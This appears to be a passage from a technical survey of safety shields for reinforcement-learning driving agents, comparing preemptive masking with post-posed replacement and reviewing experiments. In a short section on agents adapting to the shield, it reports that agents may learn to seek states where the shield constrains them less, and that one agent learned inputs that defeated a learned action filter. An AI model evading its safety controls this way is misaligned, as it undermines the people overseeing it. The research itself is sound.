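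In the car-following game, the random environment is a tractor that moves with probability ½ in each step and otherwise stands still. If the ego vehicle accelerates at g = 5 and v = 2 and then brakes as hard as it can, it collides with probability ½. At g = 6 and v = 2, the probability falls to ⅛, because a collision requires the tractor to stand still three times in a row. The shield forbids accelerating in both cases. Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm need a model with probabilities, which this shield's model lacks.

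The shield is minimal only relative to the abstraction, so it may still intervene needlessly on a real road, and the last proof does not establish how often. If the tractor never stops, accelerating at g = 6 and v = 2 leaves a gap of 4 and is safe, but the shield still blocks it. The abstraction is faithful because it includes everything the tractor does, but it is looser than necessary because it also allows the tractor to stop.

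*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that builds shields in the same way, proves the corresponding result for post-posed shields. A shield based on the maximally permissive strategy corrects the agent no more than necessary, whichever winning strategy supplies the replacement actions.

### When the road contradicts the model

The agent wins when the model fails, even though that is when a driver would most want help, because otherwise no shield would exist for any rule. If impossible observations counted as a loss for the agent, the environment player could report one in the first round, such as a tractor that jumps 40 cells backwards, and every position would be losing. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the agent to succeed only in environments that conform to the abstraction.

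An overly optimistic model can make the shield unsafe. Suppose the model assumes that the tractor always moves, so that w is always 1. The same computation now ends at smaller limits of 1, 1, 1 and 2. At g = 5 and v = 2 the shield allows the agent to accelerate, because the model predicts a gap of 3 afterwards. If the tractor stops, the gap is 2 at speed 3. This observation contradicts the model, so the game enters the paradise state, and from then on the shield permits everything. If the agent holds its speed, it collides in the next step even if the tractor moves on. Braking prevents that collision only if the tractor moves. As with the traffic light that jumps from green to red, the proof is still valid, but it no longer protects the car because its assumption about the environment was false.

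Harmless surprises have the same formal effect. If the tractor moves 2 cells in one step, the gap is larger than the original model allows, and a shield built strictly from the product game would stop protecting the car. Letting w take any value from 0 upwards in the model avoids this problem, and the limits remain 1, 1, 2 and 4 because a stationary tractor is still the worst case.

If w may also be −1, the tractor can reverse into the ego vehicle from any distance, even when the ego vehicle has stopped. The winning region is then empty, so no shield exists. To get any shield against collisions, a designer has to assume that other drivers will not do certain things they are physically able to do, and the proof depends on that assumption.

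A practical system needs a plan for when an assumption breaks. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as taking a fixed action like braking or allowing only the safest available action. The repair method of Georgescu and colleagues relies on a monitor that checks the assumptions at every step.

Another option is to look up the model's state afresh from each observation. With the optimistic tractor model, this would place the car in the state g = 2, v = 3, and the shield would at least force it to brake. But this can also lead to a state with no allowed action. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) occasionally ran into such states when they shielded a car in the CARLA simulator. They attribute these states to errors from rounding continuous motion to a grid, and report that the car never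 violated the safety specification.

### What the computation costs

Repeated passes over the whole game can be slow, because a pass may remove only one state. A faster version puts the initial losing states in a queue and works backwards from them. For each state in the queue, the program removes every action that has a transition into that state. Any state left with no actions is also losing and is added to the queue. The program handles each transition at most once, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the game. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives it as O(m + n) for m states and n edges.

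The main problem is the size of the game, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. For a junction without traffic lights, Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe each of two cars by 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds, which gives 1,071 combinations for one car and about 1.15 million for two. A third car at the same resolution would bring the total to 1.2 billion, and a fourth to 1.3 trillion. Doubling the resolution of all four variables in the two-car game would make it about 16 times larger. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, so a straightforward model of this kind can include a third car but not a fourth.

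Small games are quick to solve. Cano Córdoba and colleagues solved one for a car approaching a crossing with pedestrians in 0.8 seconds on a desktop computer, assuming observations arrive without delay. Designers can often keep a game small by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the car's destination.

Rules about acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also enlarge a game. If the state contains only the car's position, checking an acceleration limit requires three consecutive positions, and checking a jerk limit requires four. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield can store one fewer, because the step under consideration supplies the last position, but that in general it cannot store fewer than that. On a road of 100 cells, an acceleration limit then takes about 10,000 histories, compared with about a million if all three positions are stored. If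 there is also a speed limit, their program first solves for that limit and discards every history that breaks it, then considers acceleration.

The length of the rule matters too. Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, study a fragment of LTL that can express only safety rules. They point out that the number of transitions in the game grows exponentially with the number of propositions, and that in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In that case, adding one symbol to the formula can roughly square the number of states. The rule against weaving has only four states, far from this worst case.

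No method can avoid doubly exponential running time for every LTL formula, because deciding whether any strategy satisfies a formula is complete for doubly exponential time, as Arteche and Hermo (2021) recall in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) explains where the increase comes from. The usual method first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton on infinite sequences, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. It then makes this automaton deterministic, which can bring a second exponential increase. The result is a parity game, in which the winner depends on which states keep recurring, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for such games.

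Solving a safety game takes time linear in the size of the game, while the doubly exponential bound for LTL synthesis is in the length of the formula. A long safety rule can therefore still produce an enormous game. Safety rules do avoid the parity game and the difficult part of the translation. Every violation of a safety rule can be detected after finitely many steps, so an automaton on finite sequences is enough, and programs for building and simplifying such automata work well.

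Zhu and colleagues also avoid listing states one by one, by representing sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that encode a logical condition. A condition such as "the speed is 3 and the gap is at least 4" then needs no separate entry for every larger gap. In their experiments, this version performed best overall against two tools for general LTL, while their version with explicit lists beat those tools only on small formulas. The diagrams help most when the winning region has a simple description, as it does for one car behind another. With several vehicles whose positions and speeds all affect one another, the diagrams can become very large.

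## Restricting the offered actions or replacing the chosen one

After solving the safety game, the designer has to keep the agent to the safe actions. A preemptive shield does this before the agent chooses, by offering it only safe actions, while a post-posed shield waits for the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both give the same safety guarantee, but the shield's placement affects which safe action the car takes and what the agent learns from it.

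One decision in the car-following game shows the difference. The ego vehicle is 5 cells behind the tractor at speed 2, and the agent can brake to 1, hold 2 or accelerate to 3. Suppose its reward in each step is the number of cells it advances, and the discount factor is 0.9. Its neural network estimates a return of 12 for accelerating, 10 for holding and 9 for braking, so without a shield it would accelerate. The estimate of 12 may carry over from larger gaps, where accelerating is safe and increases the return. As before, the shield allows only braking and holding in this state.

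### Offering only the safe actions

With a preemptive shield, the agent receives the state (g = 5, v = 2) and the list {brake, hold}, which is the output λ(x, l) of the solved game. It chooses hold, the higher-rated of the two, and the car executes it. If the tractor moves 1 cell, the gap becomes 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 and the reward is 2. For learning, the agent stores the state (5, 2), the action hold, the reward 2 and the next state (4, 2). The shield also reads the chosen action so that it can update its own state.

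The list becomes an *action mask* inside the learning algorithm, a row of ones and zeros that marks which actions are available. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms, including PPO and the deep Q-network (DQN), have versions that accept a mask. A preemptive shield can be hard to integrate with an algorithm that has no such version.

A DQN, the kind of learner that drove the car in the pixel world, estimates a return Q(s, a) for every action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the mask has to enter such a learner in three places. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the safe actions only. When it exploits, it takes the safe action with the highest estimate. And when it learns, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

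r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum covers only the actions that are safe in the next state s′. It is easy to forget the mask in this last place. In the state (4, 2) the shield again allows only braking and holding. Suppose the network's estimates there are 13 for accelerating, 9 for holding and 8 for braking. The masked target for holding at (5, 2) is 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. Without the mask it would be 2 + 0.9 × 13 = 13.7. The car never accelerates at (4, 2), so no experience in that state would correct the 13, and the error would spread to every action that leads there.

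Policy-gradient learners such as PPO output a probability for each action and adjust these probabilities directly. Suppose the network gives accelerating 0.6, holding 0.3 and braking 0.1. The mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the others:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s)

Here φ(s, a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and the sum runs over the safe actions b. Holding now has a probability of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and braking 0.25. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows that updates computed with these masked probabilities follow a valid policy gradient, so masking does not bias the learning. The algorithm must use the masked probabilities in its update. If it recorded 0.3 for holding when the car drew that action with probability 0.75, it would also adjust the score for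 accelerating, which the mask had excluded.

A preemptive shield effectively gives the agent a different MDP, whose states each pair an original state with a shield state. Only the safe actions are available in each pair, and they have the same consequences as in the original MDP. The agent does not have to learn to avoid accelerating at (5, 2), because that action is unavailable there.

### Steering and acceleration on a continuous scale

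A mask requires a list of possible actions, and no list can include every steering angle and acceleration. Driving researchers therefore often give the agent a few high-level actions, such as "change lane left". *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) uses discrete actions where high-level decisions matter most, because they make computation efficient, and continuous actions where the vehicle needs its full range of movement. A short list makes control coarse, so an agent that can only "brake", "hold" or "accelerate" cannot choose to brake gently.

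In the literature that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed in 2022, masking appeared only with discrete actions. They propose a continuous version that stretches or squeezes the agent's whole range of commands onto the safe range. For a single command a, with A as the full range and A_φ as the safe one, the executed command is

ã = min A_φ + (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A)

Suppose the agent can command accelerations from −4 to 4 m/s², but only those from −4 to −1 m/s² are safe. Mapping the full range linearly onto the safe range changes a command of 2 m/s² to −4 + 6 × 3/8 = −1.75 m/s², so the car brakes.

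The published version also requires both ranges to have the same centre. The full range is centred on 0, which is not a safe command here, so no suitable range exists. If the safe commands ran from −4 to 1, the largest range centred on 0 would be −1 to 1, and the car could no longer brake hard. With two commands, such as steering and braking, the safe set must also be a rectangle. Tyres can supply only a limited total force, so a car can often steer hard or brake hard but not both, and a rectangle that leaves out the dangerous combination also leaves out some safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that their version can be too conservative and suggest more flexible shapes. They tested their version on a pendulum and a simulated drone.

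A post-posed shield has an easier task because it needs to check only one command and find one safe substitute. One method, *action projection*, executes the safe command closest to the proposal. With a safe range from −4 to −1, it would turn proposals of 0, 2 and 4 all into −1, so the agent collects much of its experience at the edge of the safe range and less inside it.

### Replacing an unsafe proposal

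With a post-posed shield, the agent in the car-following game sees the state (5, 2) and proposes to accelerate. The shield checks whether the worst case leads out of the winning region W, finds that it does, and sends a different action to the car. Alshiekh and colleagues define its output as

λ(x, l, a) = a if δ_G(x, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a′

where a′ is an arbitrary but fixed action with δ_G(x, l, a′) ∈ W. Suppose the designer has chosen braking for this position. The car slows to speed 1, the tractor moves 1 cell, the gap stays at 5 and the reward is 1. The preemptive shield let the car hold its speed in the same situation. The post-posed shield made it brake because the agent's proposal did not include its second choice.

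Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent supply this information by submitting several actions in order of preference. The shield then executes the first safe one. From the list (accelerate, hold), it would pick hold. The shield chooses an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. If the agent lists all three actions, ranked by estimated return, the shield executes the same action that the agent would choose under a preemptive shield.

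The two placements can still differ when the agent chooses at random, as it does while exploring. For the policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the car executes the safe actions with these probabilities:

| Shield | Hold | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive, with a mask | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Post-posed, always substitutes braking | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Post-posed, substitutes a random safe action | 0.60 | 0.40 |
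| Post-posed, with a full ranked list | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row applies if the agent draws its list one action at a time, in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues warn that replacing actions changes the distribution of executed actions, which may cause problems for *on-policy* algorithms such as PPO. These algorithms are designed to learn from data generated by the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms such as DQN can also learn from actions selected by another rule.

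### What the agent records after a replacement

After the shield replaces "accelerate" with "brake", the agent could use the resulting experience to update either action or both. Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with the reward it earned. They describe two options for the rejected action. The agent can assign it a punishment, and so learn that accelerating here is unsafe without doing it. Or the agent can assign it the executed action's reward, which here is the 1 earned by braking. The second option makes sense in a car with this shield, because proposing to accelerate at (5, 2) results in braking.

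Either method can be combined with ranked lists. For example, at a gap of 3 cells and speed 2, only braking is safe. If the agent submits the ranked list (accelerate, hold), the shield rejects both actions and brakes instead. The agent can then make three updates from a single step, one for each rejected action and one for braking.

Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible records into four types. In the example, with c as the size of the penalty, they are:

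| Type of record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | accelerate | 1 |
| Adaption penalty | accelerate | 1 − c |
| Safe action | brake | 1 |
| Both | accelerate, and separately brake | 1 − c, and separately 1 |

The next state is (5, 1) in every case, because the car ended up there. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, so that the agent does not lose the connection between an action and its result. This suits a DQN, but Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive record to work better for PPO. The policy proposes braking with a probability of 0.1, but the car brakes in 70 per cent of cases because braking is the fixed replacement. Recording every braking action as the policy's own choice would distort the update.

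*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) examines policy-gradient agents that train without a mask. Updates against invalid actions in visited states also change features that the network uses elsewhere, which can exponentially suppress valid actions in states the agent has not visited yet. An agent with a post-posed shield usually has no mask either, so punishing it for proposing to accelerate close behind a tractor could also make it less likely to accelerate on an empty road.

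The choice of learning algorithm also determines whether the agent adapts to the shield at all. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents whose executed actions can differ from those their policies select. Q-learning, on which the DQN is based, looks for estimates that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

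in which a is the executed action and the maximum covers all actions. Nothing in this equation depends on how the actions are modified, so its solution is the best policy for a car without a shield. Methods that compare whole policies by their total reward, such as evolution strategies, do adapt to the modifications.

Ignoring the shield could help if a supervisor intervenes only occasionally, since the agent would not learn to rely on the interventions. But a shield that blocks every unsafe action prevents the agent from collecting the data needed to estimate those actions' returns. A Q-learner behind such a shield therefore needs either to mask the blocked actions in its target or to record the rejected proposals in some way.

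Adapting to the shield carries a different risk. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that maximises reward while its actions are being modified has an incentive to reach states where the modifications constrain it less. In the car-following game this could be harmless, since keeping a larger gap would let the car drive faster. But if the model classifies a dangerous, high-reward manoeuvre as safe, the agent will tend to learn it during training. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. A shield computed from a game is not learned, but it may get its labels from a learned vision system.

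### Why the shield stays on after training

An agent that drives well with a preemptive shield may be unsafe if the shield is removed after training. The car never tried accelerating at (5, 2) during training, so its estimate of 12 for that action was never lowered. Without the mask, the agent would accelerate there because that action has the highest estimate. Huang and Ontañón found that their agents still behaved usefully without the mask, but they were working with games, and useful behaviour can include an occasional crash.

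A post-posed shield that passes on the reward of the executed action can leave the agent with a policy that is unsafe without the shield. At a gap of 3 cells and speed 2, the shield makes the car brake whatever the agent proposes, so all three proposals earn the same return and training doesn't favor any of them. The trained policy may well propose accelerating there. If the shield is then removed, the car will reach speed 3 with a gap of 0 or 1 cells. It will hit the tractor in that step if the tractor stands still, or in the next step if the tractor moves.

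Punishments make this less likely. If the agent subtracts c from the reward whenever the shield intervenes, proposing to accelerate is worth c less than proposing to brake. A complete and exact table of returns would therefore favour braking, but a neural network's estimates after limited training are incomplete and inexact. Alshiekh and colleagues state that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even with punishments, and that the shield must therefore stay active.

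### Adding a shield to a finished policy

Engineers can also add a shield to an already trained policy. A post-posed shield suits this case because it needs only the policy's proposed action, so the policy can be a closed product that outputs a single command and needs no information about the shield. If engineers can access the network's scores, they can instead mask those of unsafe actions, and the car will take the highest-rated safe action. In both cases the policy was trained without the restriction, so it may be poorly prepared for the situations that the shield's corrections lead to.

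This use has caused some confusion over names. Alshiekh and colleagues and Könighofer and colleagues distinguish shields by their *place* in the loop between agent and car. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, distinguish them by *time*. Their "pre-shield" is active from the start of training and their "post-shield" only after it. The two distinctions are independent:

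| | Active during and after training | Added after training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent chooses | Preemptive shield of Alshiekh and colleagues; "pre-shield" of Brorholt and colleagues | Mask on the scores of a finished network |
| After the agent chooses | Post-posed shield of Alshiekh and colleagues; "post-shielding" of Könighofer and colleagues | "Post-shield" of Brorholt and colleagues |

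Brorholt and colleagues report that pre-shielding performs better than post-shielding, but they compare opposite corners of this table. Their agents differ both in where the shield sits and in whether they trained with it, so the comparison does not show that placement caused the difference. Brorholt and colleagues attribute it to training, since an agent that learned without a shield may have adopted a strategy that conflicts with the shield added later.

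### Choosing among several safe replacements

At (5, 2) both braking and holding are safe, so a post-posed shield needs a way to choose between them. The safety proof holds for any fixed choice, but the choice can greatly affect the ride.

Suppose a trained policy proposes to accelerate in every step while the car is behind a tractor that moves 1 cell per step. If the shield always substitutes braking, the car soon settles into a four-step cycle with speeds 2, 1, 0 and 1, so it stops once per cycle. If the shield instead substitutes holding speed wherever that is safe, the car settles at speed 1 and follows the tractor at a constant gap of 3 cells. In both cases, the car is safe and advances 1 cell per step on average.

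With a ranked list, the shield would choose holding here if the policy rated it second. Holding is also the action closest to the proposed one, which is another criterion Könighofer and colleagues mention. Krasowski and colleagues list a random safe action and a *failsafe controller* (a fixed program known to keep the car safe) as simpler options. Random replacement gives a learning agent more variety but makes less use of what it has already learned. The failsafe controller may be the only option when the shield has no time to work out the whole set of safe actions.

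Cano Córdoba and colleagues choose replacements with the aim of reducing future interventions. They define the *robustness* of a state as the length of the shortest path from it to any unsafe state. The path may include unsafe actions by the agent, so robustness measures how quickly things could go wrong if nobody prevented it. In the car-following game, braking at (5, 2) leads to (4, 1) or (5, 1), depending on the tractor. From either state a crash is at least two steps away. Holding leads to (3, 2), where accelerating can cause a crash in one step, or to (4, 2), where it takes two. The average robustness is 2 after braking and 1.5 after holding, so the shield brakes. (Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose averaging for cases in which the shield does not know the exact state.)

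Searching backwards from the unsafe states gives the robustness of every state in time proportional to the size of the game. The same researchers also propose a criterion called controllability, which favours states that tolerate longer observation delays but takes more time to compute than robustness.

For the policy that always accelerates, selecting replacements by robustness means braking whenever the shield has a choice, which produces the stop-and-go cycle. This reduces interventions, because the shield corrects two of every four actions in the cycle but every action in steady following. Braking therefore suits a designer who wants few interventions, though a passenger would probably prefer holding. Brorholt and colleagues treat the choice as a further optimisation problem, and train the selection of replacements separately to minimise either the number of interventions or the driving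 cost.

### Conditions for convergence

Some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any finite MDP, given enough exploration and suitable step sizes. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such an algorithm still converges when used with a shield, because the original MDP and the shield together form another MDP.

For a preemptive shield, this is the MDP without unsafe actions. For a post-posed shield, the agent keeps all its actions, but an unsafe one now has the consequences of its replacement. If s is the state of the road, q the state of the shield and a the proposal, then the next road state s′ has the probability

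P(s′ | s, λ(q, f(s), a))

and the shield's next state follows from q, the label f(s) and the executed action. The probabilities depend only on the current pair (s, q) and the proposal, as the definition of an MDP requires. The algorithm treats the pair as an ordinary state and needs no new proof.

The policy the agent converges to is the best one the shield permits, so it may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield. Learning with neural networks generally has no convergence guarantee, and a shield does not provide one.

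The argument also requires the shield's responses to stay the same over time. A random replacement is acceptable if its distribution is constant for each combination of state and proposal. A designer could break this condition by accident by having the shield replace the proposed action with the agent's current second choice. That choice changes as the agent learns, so the same proposal can have different consequences at different points in training. If the agent submits a ranked list instead, the whole list counts as its action, and the same list always leads to the same replacement. The shields of Georgescu and colleagues are repaired when an assumption fails, so the argument has to start again after each repair.

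Finally, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state. In the car-following game it already does, because the shield uses only the gap and the speed. But the automaton for the rule against weaving records whether the last lane change was one step ago (q₁), two steps ago (q₂) or earlier (q₀), which none of the car's sensors shows.

Suppose the car approaches a slow lorry and the next lane is free. Changing lanes is worth 10 if it is legal. If the agent chooses an illegal lane change, a post-posed shield keeps the car in its lane, where it must soon brake hard, which is worth 0. Slowing down early is worth 6. An agent that can observe the automaton's state should change lanes in q₀ and slow down in q₁ and q₂.

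An agent that cannot see the automaton's state must treat all three cases alike. If half of its visits to this situation occur in q₀, proposing a lane change earns 5 on average, less than the 6 it earns by slowing down. The agent will therefore always slow down, earning 4 less than it could have whenever the change would have been legal. If four-fifths of the visits occur in q₀, proposing the change earns 8 on average, so the agent will always propose it and earn 6 less than it would have by slowing down whenever the shield refuses.

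Those shares also depend on the agent's own driving. Once the agent stops changing lanes, the automaton stays in q₀, where a lane change is always legal, so the few changes it tries while exploring earn 10. The agent then starts changing lanes often, proposes more of the changes in q₁ and q₂, and the average falls again. Its estimates can keep rising and falling this way without converging. The shield still prevents every illegal lane change because it tracks the automaton's state.

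The list of actions a preemptive shield offers gives the agent partial information about the shield's state. If "change lane" is missing, the automaton must be in q₁ or q₂. But the agent cannot tell whether it will be able to change lanes in the next step or only in the one after, which may decide whether it has to brake for the lorry. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's input solves the problem for both kinds of shield. For this rule, a counter of the steps since the last lane change is enough, and it can stop at three.

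## What experiments show about the two kinds of shield

The convergence argument doesn't show how fast an agent learns with each kind of shield or how much reward it loses. Only experiments can show this, and most compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one rather than comparing preemptive and post-posed shields.

### A car among stationary walls

Alshiekh and colleagues ran their driving test in the pixel world, where a deep Q-network chooses the car's heading and the shield reacts to nearby walls. The agent explores by picking headings at random, favoring those with higher ratings. The researchers computed both a preemptive and a post-posed shield for this car.

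The shielded car never crashed, and its reward per episode rose faster than that of the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Part of this lead comes from the scoring, since a crash brings a penalty and a restart. A car that cannot crash would therefore score higher even if it steered no better. Alshiekh and colleagues report neither the number of crashes nor the number of training runs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

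Their plot has one curve for shielded learning and one for unshielded learning, so it doesn't compare the two placements. The shielded curve is labeled "without punishment", and they define punishments only for post-posed shields, so the shield was probably post-posed. The world had stationary walls but no other traffic.

The same researchers did vary the settings of a shield in a simpler world, a 15-by-9 grid. A robot had to visit two coloured regions in order while another agent circled the centre. Only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and was not punished for rejected ones found the best route. Robots that submitted a single action or were punished learned worse routes, although the shield kept all of them safe. In a smaller grid with bombs, a shielded robot with three ranked actions reached the highest score, while an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions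 never did.

Shields often speed up learning, but not always. In the water-tank example, shielded agents reached the best policy much sooner than unshielded ones. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations but did not change the agent's performance.

### Cruise control with an early or a late shield

Brorholt and colleagues tested a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. Both cars can accelerate, hold their speed or slow down. One agent had the shield from the start of training and chose only among safe actions. Another trained for 12,000 episodes without a shield, with a penalty of 10 for safety violations, and got the shield afterwards. (The shield came from sampled simulations of the cars' motion, so its safety is a statistical finding and not a proof.)

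For the late shield, the experiments compared three more deliberate ways of choosing a replacement action with a random choice among the safe actions. Percentages are changes relative to the random choice.

| When the shield was active | Replacement for an unsafe action | Average cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training only | random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training only | chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
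| After training only | chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| After training only | the agent's highest-rated safe action | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| During and after training | none needed | 6,912 (−39.2%) | not applicable |

(The published table has −1.1 per cent for the agent's own preference, which must be a slip, because 11,493 is more than 11,371.)

Having the shield on during training cut the cost by 39 per cent. The best replacement rule, which took another 4,000 episodes to learn, achieved less than a seventh of that reduction. The table gives no spread, so the differences of a few per cent between the rules could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain the 39 per cent. Brorholt and colleagues also found that early shielding did better overall across five systems, including the car, a bouncing ball, a voltage converter and an oil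 pump. For that comparison, they trained every agent ten times and evaluated it on 1,000 runs each time.

When the penalty for violations was small, agents without a shield had the lowest costs of any agents, but they violated the safety rule. Larger penalties made them safer but did not eliminate violations.

The car-following game shows how a late shield can raise the cost. If the tractor moves 1 cell in every training step and the agent's cost in each step is the gap between them, an agent without a shield learns to close the gap to 1 cell and keep it there. It doesn't crash during training because the tractor never stops.

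An engineer now adds the shield, whose model allows for the tractor stopping. A car coming from farther back can then get no closer than 3 cells. At that gap and speed 1, its policy still proposes to accelerate, but the shield blocks this because speed 2 requires a gap of 4. If the shield picks a random safe action instead, the car holds its speed half the time and otherwise brakes to a standstill, drops back to 4 cells and has to catch up. Its gap averages 3.4 cells, and the shield intervenes in 60 per cent of steps. An agent trained with the shield would have learned to hold its speed at 3 cells and would need no correction there.

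The game also reproduces the trade-off in the table. A shield that replaces a refused acceleration with braking intervenes half as many times as one that holds the speed, but the average gap grows from 3 to 3.5 cells.

In the game, holding the speed removes the late shield's entire disadvantage. In the cruise-control test, no replacement rule came close to doing so, probably because a rule affects only the steps in which the shield intervenes. In all other steps, the car still follows the policy it learned without a shield.

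This agrees with the explanation by Brorholt and colleagues that the learned strategy conflicts with the shield. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly argues that post-posed shields on agents that have already been trained can force safe but inferior behaviour in dangerous situations. Minimal interference may add to the problem because the shield intervenes only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, and by then few good actions may be left.

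The row for the agent's own preference is evidence that the gap comes from when the shield is active, not from its place in the loop. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with the agent's highest-rated safe one, the car does exactly what it would do with a mask on the trained network. The cost in that row, 11,493, is therefore also the cost of a preemptive shield added after training. With the shield in the same effective place from the start of training, the cost was 6,912.

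Brorholt and colleagues did not make the reverse comparison, which would require training an agent behind a post-posed shield, so we cannot tell from their figures whether such an agent would come close to 6,912 or stay well above it.

### Masking, replacement and projection on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared protection placed at different points in the loop, keeping it active throughout training. Their agents had to balance a pendulum upright in one task and hold a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances in the other. Neither task involved driving. The drone can move only in a vertical plane, and its state consists of six numbers.

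They computed a set of states in which some command always keeps the system inside the set, despite any disturbance within fixed bounds. They used this set instead of a temporal-logic rule, and it plays the same role as the winning region of a safety game. Masking, projection and replacement with a random safe action all used the same set.

The experiments used DQN, PPO with both discrete and continuous actions, and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. Each combination had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the drone.

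No protected agent violated the safety limits, while unprotected agents did so during training. On the pendulum, nearly all combinations ended with about the same reward. On the drone, replacement earned more than masking or projection on average over the five learners, but results varied widely between learners. The table gives the final scores for three learners, with standard deviations over 30 episodes. Scores closer to zero are better. All protected agents recorded the action they had proposed.

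| Learner | Masking | Random replacement | Projection | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.25 ± 0.14 | −0.13 ± 0.16 | −0.34 ± 0.14 | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.43 ± 0.09 | −0.39 ± 0.06 | −0.31 ± 0.10 | −0.86 ± 0.01 |
| TD3 | −0.16 ± 0.03 | −0.19 ± 0.04 | −0.25 ± 0.05 | −0.90 ± 0.05 |

Replacement performs best for discrete PPO, projection for continuous PPO and masking for TD3, but several of the differences between methods are smaller than the spread in the results. Continuous masking was also restricted to safe ranges with the same centre as the full range, which affects its results.

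Discrete PPO is the closest match to a driving agent that picks from a short list of manoeuvres. With it, replacement had a better average score than masking, but the ranges overlapped widely. Despite this lower average, Krasowski and colleagues describe masking as easy to implement and effective for discrete actions.

With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a solution, and it then needed a backup action. Projected commands also tend to leave the system in a state with few safe actions, and if the agent makes several unsafe proposals in a row, very few soon remain. A car whose shield always brakes just hard enough could end up in the same position.

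With random replacement, discrete PPO's score depended heavily on which action it recorded after a correction. It scored −0.13 when it recorded its own proposal and −0.42 when it recorded the replacement. In the final episodes, the safety check changed 2 per cent of its actions in the first case and 82 per cent in the second. Recording the replacement lowered continuous PPO's score much less, from −0.39 to −0.43. TD3, which can learn from actions that its policy did not choose, scored −0.19 when it recorded its own proposal and −0.18 when it recorded the replacement. These results fit the expectation that an on-policy learner does worse when its data contain another program's choices, although the size of the loss varied.

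Averaged over the learners, subtracting a constant penalty whenever the safety check intervened gave the best results on the drone. But in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, punishments had led to worse routes. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may fail altogether, so a designer of a driving agent would have to test it.

They think their findings are likely to transfer to real systems because engineers often model a complicated system as a simple one plus a disturbance. That argument is stronger for the safety result than for the ranking of methods. Keeping a drone stationary involves no road users and no conflict between progress and caution, both of which may well affect which method learns best.

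### Comparisons on driving tasks

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues mentions three relevant driving experiments. In adaptive cruise control, Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection. Wang (2022) compared the two methods in deployment and found that the masked agent reached its goal less often. This may be because the masked agent could choose among only three actions, while the projected agent had a continuous range. Könighofer and colleagues (2020) also studied cruise control, using shields computed from LTL. Both masking and replacement improved learning speed and performance, but the survey does not report which did better.

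More recent work has not filled the gap. According to *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), most studies of masking use simulators unrelated to driving, or apply fixed masks that ignore the car's current state. The paper reports no known earlier work that jointly benchmarked state-dependent methods in a realistic driving simulator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does involve roads. The agent chooses routes on two maps and has to avoid places such as a school during school hours or a street with pedestrians. It learns to estimate the risk of each *option*, a course of action that can last several steps, and a shield uses these estimates. Over ten training runs, this agent had considerably fewer violations than the baselines and quickly learned an optimal policy. However, because the estimates are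 learned, they don't prove that the agent is safe, and the paper compares whole methods rather than shield placements.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares masked and unshielded agents in grid worlds. An unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

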